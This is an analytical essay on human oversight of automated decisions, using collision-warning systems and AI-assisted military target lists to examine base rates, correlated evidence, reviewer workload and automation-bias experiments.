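The detector should raise the alarm when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a real case as from a harmless one. To find β, divide the odds against a real case by the number of times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, measuring how bad each error is by comparison with the right response. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a real emergency, so the odds against it are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary tone, β is about 10, and the car should sound the tone as soon as the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%. If a miss is only ten times as bad as unnecessary emergency braking, β is about 1,000, and the car should not brake until the probability exceeds 9%. The formula thus supports warning early and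 braking late. It also means that most of a system's warnings can be false even when its threshold is right.

For a list of candidate targets, the harm from a false alarm depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects nearly all false entries, each one takes a few minutes of work, and a low threshold makes sense because it misses fewer real targets. If the reviewer accepts most of them, the same threshold may lead to civilian deaths. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore relying on an estimate of how well people will check the list. The formula also assumes that any harm can be traded against any other, but the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians regardless of what they would achieve.

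### Rare emergencies and frequent alarms

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct:

positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

A hypothetical car encounters one real emergency in every 10,000 traffic situations. Its warning system detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless situations. Over those 10,000 situations, it produces on average 0.99 correct warnings and about 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct. The system is very good at telling emergencies from harmless situations, but most of its warnings are false because harmless situations outnumber emergencies 9,999 to 1.

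Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out this problem in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, when such systems were still new. They argued that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate would give mostly false warnings, and that experience with other technologies showed how much drivers dislike these. Finding out how people respond to such systems takes separate experiments. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) found that simulator drivers correctly ignored 98.3% of false alarms when a quarter of the alarms were false, but only 60.7% when three quarters were. Even the less reliable system's alarms were right 25% of the time, far more often than those of the system in the example.

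Detecting every emergency would raise the share of correct warnings only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but with the same sensors, the system would also miss more emergencies. If both curves are normal (the standard bell shape), a threshold that cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01% raises the share of correct warnings to about 49% and the share of missed emergencies from 1% to about 4.5%. These estimates depend on the far ends of the curves, where engineers have the fewest observations and the normal shape is least certain.

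The figure of 9% also depends on what counts as a situation and as an emergency. A driver who has already seen the braking car gains little from a correct warning. If drivers noticed nine out of ten emergencies on their own, fewer than 1% of the warnings would be both correct and new to them. The system misses only one emergency in a million situations, so a driver who learns to rely on its silence will almost always be right, but will be unprepared when it does miss one.

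### A list of candidate targets and its reviewer

Valid targets may be more common among the objects that targeting software examines than emergencies are in traffic. Suppose, again for illustration only, that 100 of 10,000 objects are valid targets, and that the software lists 95% of these and 5% of the others. The list then has 95 valid entries and 495 invalid ones. The software is right about 95% of the objects in each group, but only about 16% of its list is correct. One therefore cannot tell from an accuracy figure, such as the 60% reported for Maven, how much of a list is correct without also knowing the base rate.

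A reviewer now checks the list and accepts 90% of the valid entries. How much this improves the list depends mainly on how many false entries the reviewer also accepts.

| Stage (illustrative figures) | Valid | Not valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Software's list | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Reviewer accepts 90% of valid and 20% of false entries | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |
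| Reviewer accepts 90% of valid and 60% of false entries | 85.5 | 297 | 22% |

A reviewer might accept 20% of the false entries after checking them against separate information, such as a recent report from an observer on the ground. That share could rise to 60% if the reviewer has only the image that misled the software, even if the reviewer works just as hard and accepts the same number of valid targets. In that case only 22% of the accepted targets would be valid, but commanders who assume the check is independent would expect 46%.

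Even a 46% share of valid targets among those accepted would be far too low for strikes. For 90% of accepted targets to be valid, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the valid entries would have to accept no more than about 2% of the false ones. More checks could achieve this if each adds new information.

A higher base rate would help as well. If the software searched only an area where 10% of the objects were valid targets, 68% of its list would be correct before anyone reviewed it. The base rate can also fall during a war, as an army destroys its enemy's launchers or the enemy hides them. A smaller share of the list is then correct even if the software performs as before, and an analyst who learned to trust it in the first week has no obvious sign of the change.

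### When shared evidence counts twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much an independent check can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI use different evidence, and each detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is 6.5% if one of them has flagged the patient and 83.1% if both have. But if the physician flags the patient only because the AI did, the probability stays at 6.5%.

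Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating such overlapping evidence as independent. To calculate its effect, Amin and colleagues imagine a person and an AI who estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence, or cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person's evidence has precision *h*, the AI's has precision *a*, and what everyone knew beforehand has precision *p*. (Precision is the inverse of the variance, so it grows with the number of cues.) The average squared errors are:

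- person alone: 1 ÷ (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (*p* + *a*)
- person who uses the AI's estimate and ignores the overlap: 1 ÷ *T* + 2λ*a* ÷ *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The last term is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when the person and the AI share no cues. From these formulas it follows that the pair does worse than the AI alone when

2λ*a*(*p* + *a*) > *h*(*p* + *h* + *a*).

For example, suppose *p* and *h* are both 1, *a* is 1.3, and the person already knows two thirds of the AI's cues. The person's error is 0.50 alone and 0.46 with the AI's help, which is still worse than the AI's error alone, 0.43. With the same overlap but an *a* below about 0.67, the person would do better without the AI, because its few new cues would not make up for the double-counting. If the overlap is less than half, even a weak AI helps.

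A person who knew the overlap and corrected for it would never do worse with the AI than either would alone. Amin and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the way people combine evidence. They conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually outperform the pair. One remedy they propose is to train AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. For an analyst, this would favour software that searches radio signals or older photographs over software that gives a second opinion on the image already on the screen.

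*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. Low trust can partly offset correlation neglect, because a person who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence counted twice. In the model, the AI must reach 80% of a person's capability before it helps someone who ignores a 90% overlap between its evidence and their own. If the person gives the AI's evidence only half weight, 60% is enough. Training analysts to trust a system fully could therefore do harm if the system mostly repeats what they know.

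In their data, however, people made a different mistake and trusted the AI too little. They analysed an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers paired with OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 85.1%, although GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. This confirms that people can make a stronger AI's answers worse, but here the main cause was that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence overlapped with the workers' own, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The experiment does not show how people behave when overlap is high, as it would be for an analyst who examines the same image as the software.

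### How much of the decision is the person's

Many governments promise that a person will approve every strike. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that this settles only role responsibility, the duty an organisation assigns to someone. They want to measure causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. If *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the machine's classification, the person's share is

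causal share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*).

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each possible action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 bits when someone always takes the same action and 1 bit when they take each of two actions half the time. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the machine's classification. A person who always follows the machine has a share of 0, and a person whose choices are unrelated to the machine's has a share of 1.

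Suppose a machine marks half of all objects as targets, and the operator engages 90% of the marked objects and 10% of the rest. The operator engages half of the objects overall, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the machine's classification can predict the operator's choice correctly 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The operator's share is therefore 47%, even though the operator disagrees with the machine in only 10% of cases. In the illustrative target list above, the reviewer's share is about 40% after the better check and 24% after the check that relies on shared data.

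Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or look-alikes, with an operator who can overrule it in either direction. They assume an ideal operator who knows how well both the operator and the machine can tell the two apart, and who combines the evidence optimally. The better the machine is compared with the operator, the more often the operator should follow it, and the smaller the operator's share becomes. For instance, with a d′ of 1 for the operator and 2.3 for the machine, the share can be as low as 12%, even though the operator decides every case. In this model it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise an attack or can only stop one. Douer and Meyer therefore call broadly stated policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading.

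Douer and Meyer tested the predictions with students at Tel Aviv University who played quality inspectors. Each participant saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Intact items were mostly short and defective ones mostly long. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Douer and Meyer controlled the participants' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of the two groups overlapped. The first experiment had 60 participants, each of whom used a weak and a strong machine. The second had 30 participants with low sensitivity, who used a strong machine at two thresholds.

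| Experiment | Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Machine's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | Same as person's best | 69% | 77% |
| First | 1 | 2.3 | Same as person's best | 12% | 46% |
| First | 2.3 | 1 | Same as person's best | 87% | 85% |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | Same as person's best | 47% | 60% |
| Second | 1 | 2.3 | Same as person's best | 12% | 43% |
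| Second | 1 | 2.3 | Much lower | 73% | 85% |

Predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six rows, so the model predicts the pattern well, but a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors. Participants with low sensitivity and a strong machine contributed more than three times as much as predicted, and their extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, person and machine together had a d′ of 2.0 in this condition, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so participants would have done better by following the light every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this to participants overestimating their own ability.

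In the last row, the detector was good but its threshold was set too low. It caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones, so only 51% of its red lights were correct. Participants relied mostly on their own weaker judgement, much as the model predicts for an ideal user. A low threshold can seem cautious to the designer but prevent users from benefiting from most of the machine's ability.

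The measure counts influence whether it is good or bad, which is a weakness for targeting. An analyst who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. One who examines every entry thoroughly and agrees each time has a share of 0, the same as one who clicks "accept" without looking. The measure can help designers compare systems over many decisions, as Douer and Meyer intend, but a low share does not prove that a particular analyst was careless. To determine that, investigators would need to know what the analyst looked at and whether it could have revealed the mistake.

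### Shared errors and changing conditions

The calculations so far treat hit rates and false alarm rates as constant, but Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they may vary in real systems. Snow can lower a camera's sensitivity, and an enemy can build decoys that resemble whatever the software looks for. A reviewer who accepts 20% of false entries in the morning may accept far more after reviewing hundreds of entries, or with only seconds for each.

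The models also simplify what the person and the machine know. Douer and Meyer assume that the two observe unrelated properties of an object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Amin and colleagues allow them to share evidence, but every cue in their model is correct on average, so more cues always bring an ideal user closer to the truth. This assumption suits a blurred image better than a false database entry, which repeated checks of the database would not correct.

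Such an entry can invalidate the target-list calculation. Suppose that 50 of the 9,900 objects that are not valid targets are civilian buildings listed as military in an old database, and that both the software and the reviewer rely on this database. All 50 could be accepted as targets, because the software would match each building to its military label and the reviewer would find the same label when checking. The average rates from the example would give fewer than one, since the software would list 5% of the buildings and the reviewer would accept 20% of those. If examiners took the correct answers for a test from the same database, they would count all 50 as hits.

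## Calculating how much time a person has

Checking a doubtful database entry against a newer photograph takes time, and drivers and targeting staff often have very little. They may have too little time for a single decision, as when a car is seconds from a crash, or too many decisions to make, as when software lists candidate targets faster than anyone can check them. Simple formulas give a rough estimate of both limits.

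### One decision that comes too fast

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) towards a stationary lorry. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, and the brakes then slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, a plausible rate for hard braking on a dry road.

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The car covers about 42 metres while the driver reacts and 48 metres while braking, so the driver needs about 90 metres. A system that brakes at once needs only the 48 metres. In terms of time to collision, the warning has to come at 3.2 seconds, while automatic braking can wait until 1.7 seconds. (The car actually takes longer to stop, 5.0 and 3.5 seconds, because time to collision assumes a constant speed.)

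The driver's time budget is the time to collision at the moment of the warning, minus the 1.7 seconds the brakes need. If the warning comes at 2.5 seconds, as in the earlier example of staged thresholds, the driver has 0.8 seconds to react, which is too short. The driver starts braking only 1 second before the predicted collision, and the car hits the lorry at about 65 km/h. Automatic full braking at 1 second leads to the same impact speed. At 50 km/h the brakes need only 0.9 seconds, so the same automatic braking just prevents the crash.

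The result also depends on the driver and the road. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up and understand the warning needs 118 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If a wet road halves the deceleration, even the quicker driver needs 138 metres.

Designers could give drivers more time by warning them earlier, but the software would then have to predict further ahead from weaker evidence. If a moving car can speed up or slow down at up to 2 metres per second squared, after *t* seconds it can be up to *t*² metres from its predicted position. That is about 3 metres after 1.7 seconds but 10 metres after 3.2 seconds. Some dangers also pass without the driver doing anything. If the car ahead needs one more second to turn off the road, a warning 3.2 seconds before the predicted collision is a false alarm, while a system with a threshold of 1.7 seconds would not issue a warning.

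Between 3.2 and 1.7 seconds before the predicted collision, a driver who has not yet begun to react can no longer stop in time, but the machine can. This is the main argument for letting AEB act without the driver's consent. At high speed, however, the driver may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so at 100 km/h a swerve can succeed after it is too late to brake. Automatic braking at 1.7 seconds would therefore interrupt some drivers who were about to swerve safely. To avoid this, designers have to make the system brake later and accept that the car may slow down but still hit the obstacle.

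Targeting staff can also face sudden deadlines. In War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*, a former targeting officer with a Marine task force in Iraq describes a strike on a house where fighters stored weapons. Two aircraft were about to begin their final approach when four men walked into the drone's view and entered the house. They were visible for only a few seconds, and the picture was too poor to show whether they carried weapons. A colleague phoned to ask whether the target was still valid. The officer thought it was, because the men's behaviour matched what the staff had seen there before. The aircraft bombed the house a few minutes later. The officer is still not certain that the men were fighters and writes that the situation "didn't allow for time to consider". Unlike a driver, though, the staff could presumably have gained time by telling the aircraft to wait.

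### A stream of decisions that is too long

Now suppose that a reviewer needs one minute on average to check a candidate target. In theory the reviewer can handle 60 an hour, but cases arrive at random and some take longer than others. Several may come in at once after a quiet spell, and the reviewer cannot use the idle minutes afterwards. Cases therefore have to wait even if there are fewer than 60 an hour. In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, the average wait depends on utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy:

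average wait = time per case × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before the check | Cases still undecided after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute | 8% |
| 42 | 70% | 2.3 minutes | 22% |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 43% |
| 58 | 97% | 29 minutes | 85% |
| 70 | Above capacity | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Eight more cases an hour, from 50 to 58, make the average wait almost six times as long. Above 60, the queue grows without limit. At 70 cases an hour, for example, the backlog grows by 10 every hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift. (The averages apply to a long period at a constant rate, so a reviewer who starts with an empty queue will have shorter waits at first.)

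The last column matters when a missile launcher may leave in five minutes. At 58 cases an hour, if the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, most decisions about such launchers come too late. The reviewer can take urgent cases first, but the others then wait longer.

The same kind of arithmetic can estimate how long reviewers would have at Maven's reported volumes. If ten people were on duty around the clock, an assumed figure, they would provide 240 reviewer-hours a day. Reviewing every candidate would then allow 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 candidates a day, but only 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000. If reviewers spent 70% of their time on duty reviewing, these times would fall to about 10 and 2 minutes. To keep the full 14.4 minutes at the higher volume, the military would need 50 people on duty. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,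 critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. On these assumptions, whether their concern is justified depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the software.

### How a high workload affects people

The queueing formula assumes that reviewers work equally well however busy they are. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. For the reviewer in the example, that limit would be 42 cases an hour rather than 60. The 70% figure may not transfer exactly to people who check images, and Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of work.

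Cummings and Mitchell wanted to know how many drones one person can supervise. An older formula uses the time a drone can manage without attention (neglect time) and the time a person needs to help it (interaction time). They added waiting time:

number of drones = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose that a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. If no drone had to wait for that help, one person could supervise ten drones. If each drone has to wait two minutes, the number falls to four. Drones wait partly because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, and partly because the operator has not noticed that a drone needs help.

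In one simulation, operators supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice problems. Even in a highly automated version, where operators mainly handled exceptions, including waiting times lowered the prediction by 36%. Automation can therefore shorten the queue of tasks without ensuring that the operator knows when to intervene.

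In an experiment with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010, *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*) found that busier operators took longer to turn their attention to a vehicle that needed it. Adding this effect to their simulation made its predictions more accurate, including those for other combinations of vehicles. Real delays at high utilisation may therefore be longer than those in the table.

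Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12, perhaps because they mix watching a vehicle with helping it, which takes more effort. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a Coventry University study, had 24 participants only monitor between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburb. One of the researchers said in TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. A person who also had to solve the vehicles' problems would probably manage fewer.

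Some queueing models allow for such limits. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which a person's working speed depends on how busy they have recently been. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) suggests a rest after a task if utilisation has become too high:

rest = τ × ln(current utilisation ÷ best utilisation)

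Here τ sets how quickly utilisation falls during a rest. If τ is 20 minutes and the best utilisation is 70%, an operator at 90% should rest for five minutes. The rest would protect the quality of the next decisions, but new cases would keep arriving meanwhile.

### Speed and accuracy

A reviewer with a long queue can also check each case faster. When 58 cases arrive an hour, shortening the average check from 60 to 50 seconds cuts the average wait from 29 minutes to about three and a half. Commanders would notice the shorter wait immediately, but they might not discover a decline in accuracy for weeks, if ever.

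How much accuracy a reviewer loses by deciding faster depends on how much evidence the extra time would have added. If every second of looking adds an equal amount of new evidence, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the time spent. A reviewer who reaches a d′ of 2 in a minute classifies 84% of cases correctly if valid and invalid cases are equally common and both kinds of error count the same. With half a minute per case, the reviewer classifies 76% correctly. The reviewer then decides twice as many cases an hour but makes 29 errors instead of 10. If the only evidence is one blurred image, however, the second half-minute may add almost nothing, and the reviewer would do better to spend it looking for another source.

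*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) treats the time allowed for each decision as an optimisation problem. More time on one case makes a correct decision more likely, but the waiting cases, such as camera feeds, lose value in the meantime. The model calculates how long a person should spend on each case, or how slowly the system should release cases if every decision must reach a given accuracy. The second calculation makes more sense for strikes, because commanders can set the minimum accuracy first and then adjust the number of cases to meet it.

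*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) describes a similar system, in which software recommends how thoroughly the operator should examine each case. When enough cases are waiting, the best policy can be to skip some. The paper advises designers to limit incoming cases to prevent this. Without such a limit, using this kind of policy in a targeting system could result in reviewers checking least carefully at the busiest moments of a war.

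### Data overload and filtering

The targeting officer in Iraq also faced the problem that targeting software should solve. One possible target was a former army depot of more than 45 square kilometres, and the officer had to find out which of its hundred-plus bunkers the fighters used. A drone circled above part of the site while an analyst noted any activity. The officer then watched hours of video that at least two other people had already watched and copied still images into PowerPoint. According to War on the Rocks, the work took several months, and the officer believes AI could have reduced it to weeks. The estimate is untested, but software could plausibly save time by finding the few minutes of video in which anything moves.

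*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) distinguishes three explanations of data overload, each with its own remedy. If the screen is too cluttered, designers should show less. If people have too little time to analyse everything, software should do some of the work. If people can't tell in advance which data will matter, because the meaning of a piece of data depends on its context, designers should organise the data so that people can recognise relationships and unexpected changes.

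Woods and colleagues consider context the most basic problem. Their examples include the 1997 civil war in Zaire, where many reports announced that rebels had taken a town. The capture of Lubumbashi mattered because of control of mineral resources, and the capture of Kasindi because Ugandan allies had crossed the border. Early reports about the rebel leader Kabila would have seemed minor until he became prominent. A filter that ranks data by their usual importance could therefore hide what an unusual situation makes important. Users may be able to call up the hidden data, but they first need a reason to look. Woods and colleagues also observe that users of search software often prefer results sorted by date or source to those sorted by "relevance", because they know what the order means.

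Their solution is to highlight what seems important while keeping the rest in view. That works for a control room with a few hundred instruments, but an analyst cannot keep 10,000 objects in view, so targeting software has to leave most of them out. Software can use more context today than it could in 1998, but it cannot use context that nobody has recorded.

Filtering moves part of the risk to the items that nobody sees, because people reviewing the list can find only its false alarms, however carefully they check. In the illustrative target list from the previous section, the software listed 590 of 10,000 objects and missed five valid targets among the other 9,410. If it had missed 50, the list would have contained 545 entries, and a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

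### Long watches with little to do

Unlike an overloaded reviewer, a driver who supervises partial driving automation on an empty motorway has nothing to decide for a long time, and vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes the same risk for drone operators, whose missions are often monotonous. Researchers disagree about the cause. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces need not use such displays, so if Hancock is right, better ones could solve much of the problem. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself makes the decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns people from active controllers into monitors. If so, designers would have to give people more to do.

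In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time on average, and even four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer, who scored only 1% below the best, regularly switched between the task and other activities. Brief distraction can therefore do little harm if the task allows pauses.

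A driver cannot rely on this strategy. If a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead at 100 km/h, the driver in the stopping-distance example has to notice it within 2.2 seconds. Looking at a phone for three seconds is enough to cause a crash if the car does not brake by itself. The system in the experiment also gave participants events to respond to, whereas a car that fails to detect the lorry gives no signal.

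### More staff, fewer candidates or more time

At 58 cases an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average wait from 29 minutes to 18 seconds. Each reviewer would then be working about half the time, which leaves room for busy periods and more thorough checks. But a second reviewer who sees only the same image is not an independent check.

The military could instead reduce the number of candidates by raising the software's threshold. In the target-list example, assuming normal curves, shortening the list from 590 entries to 427 raises the number of missed targets from five to about seven. The caseload would fall from 58 an hour to 42, and the share decided within five minutes would rise from 15% to 78%. If many targets can move away quickly, the shorter list could lead to more valid strikes despite the extra misses. Alternatively, software could reduce its demands only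 when workload is high, as in some experiments with adaptive support.

Neither measure shows what the software misses, so someone has to examine a random sample of the discarded items. If the software has missed five targets, a sample of 500 has a 24% chance of including at least one. If it has missed 50, the chance is 93%. Sampling can therefore expose a serious failure but cannot confirm that the system is working well. Checking 500 items at a minute each takes more than eight hours, so it is better done away from the urgent queue. The sample also has to include raw images or video, because an object that the software never detected will not be among its discarded items. Woods and colleagues suggested a related tool that would warn analysts when they had read too narrow a selection of the available reports.

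Longer deadlines help if the reviewer can keep up on average. At 50 cases an hour, extending the deadline from 5 to 15 minutes reduces the share of late decisions from 43% to 8%. At 70 an hour, the extension is soon useless, because after an hour and a half the backlog alone takes 15 minutes to clear. In war, taking longer may also give an advantage to an enemy who decides faster. But Gary Corn, the former Pentagon legal counsel, told Lyngaas that speed is partly a choice, and compared the current US approach to sprinting with scissors. Drivers can give themselves more time by slowing down or keeping a larger gap. Slowing to 80 km/h reduces the stopping distance in the first example from 90 metres to 64.

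## Experiments on people who decide with imperfect advice

In war or traffic, investigators often cannot establish whether a person who followed a machine's wrong advice could have recognized that it was wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. They can also compare people who get different kinds of help with people who get none. But mistakes in a laboratory are not fatal, most participants are students or members of the public, and the task is usually far simpler than a real one.

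### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on target identification was an online game within a survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples represent only city dwellers. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

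Ten test rounds followed, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. Participants gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then change their answer, and they did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

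Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how this depends on a person's background in AI. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people change their answer after advice from the AI.

| Participant's background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
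|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as reading about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret this curve as slight algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and appropriate reliance among those who know most. The curve has the shape they predicted, but it cannot support the whole interpretation, because it counts a participant who corrected a mistake thanks to the AI the same as one whom the AI misled. The people with the strongest background changed their answers least often, but they may have either recognised the bad advice or ignored advice of any quality. There were also few of them. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined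 index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

Many participants could also barely do the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. For these participants, following wrong advice was hardly automation bias, because they could get little information from the pictures.

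The other effects were small. After AI advice, participants changed their answers 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds and 1.7 points more often when the survey described the AI as well tested. For each practice aircraft they had identified correctly, they changed their answers about 1 point less often. Together, the factors in this model explained less than 2% of the variation. The effect of time pressure can't be separated from other effects in the harder rounds, because those rounds gave people less time, hid one feature of the aircraft completely and always came last.

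### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a bonus of 0.1% of the course points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

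Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could tell whether the advice was right by studying the picture carefully.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted share who follow the AI when its advice is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
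| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The predicted shares account for age, sex, practice results, trust in AI and background in AI, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

The real difference may be even larger. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right; everyone else had already chosen the answer it recommended. If both groups' first answers were right as often in these rounds as during practice, wrong advice led the cadets to give up about 11% of their correct first answers, and the public about 35%.

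Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Their numbers make this doubtful. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The calculation uses 516 rounds, almost the same number, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Such a cadet had nothing to change but would still count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it. The experiment therefore provides evidence on how people handle bad advice, but little on whether they reject good advice. Showing that the cadets were "better calibrated", as Kahn and colleagues put it, would require both.

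It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as reasons, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets had volunteered, 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample, and they took the test three years after the public did. In the statistical model, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. This result makes knowledge of AI a less likely explanation and fits poorly with the curve from the nine countries, though the model used only 870 rounds.

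Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), but whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The public responded to neither. (The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the percentages.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of justified confidence. However, the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the "well tested" adviser more. Doing so would help them in the army only if the army's tests were good.

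Neither experiment closely resembles a real strike. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, without combat stress or a commander waiting for the result. The game could not measure errors of omission, because it never required people to notice something the adviser had not mentioned. Everyone also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas users of a targeting system often see the machine's label first.

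### Lists, recommendations and the right to fire

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury tested how the form of advice affects decisions in a simulated air defence task, where participants had to identify and engage aircraft. Some received information about each aircraft's status, while others received a recommendation about its identity. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports that imperfect advice did more harm as a recommendation than as status information.

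Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) confirmed this in the simulated battlefield described earlier, where they compared the plain list of pairings with the three grades of recommendation. The software was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did, and the single best option helped most. Recommendations also made decisions faster. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with every kind of recommendation, including the ranked list, but not with the plain list. Designers therefore cannot avoid the problem just by showing several options instead of one.

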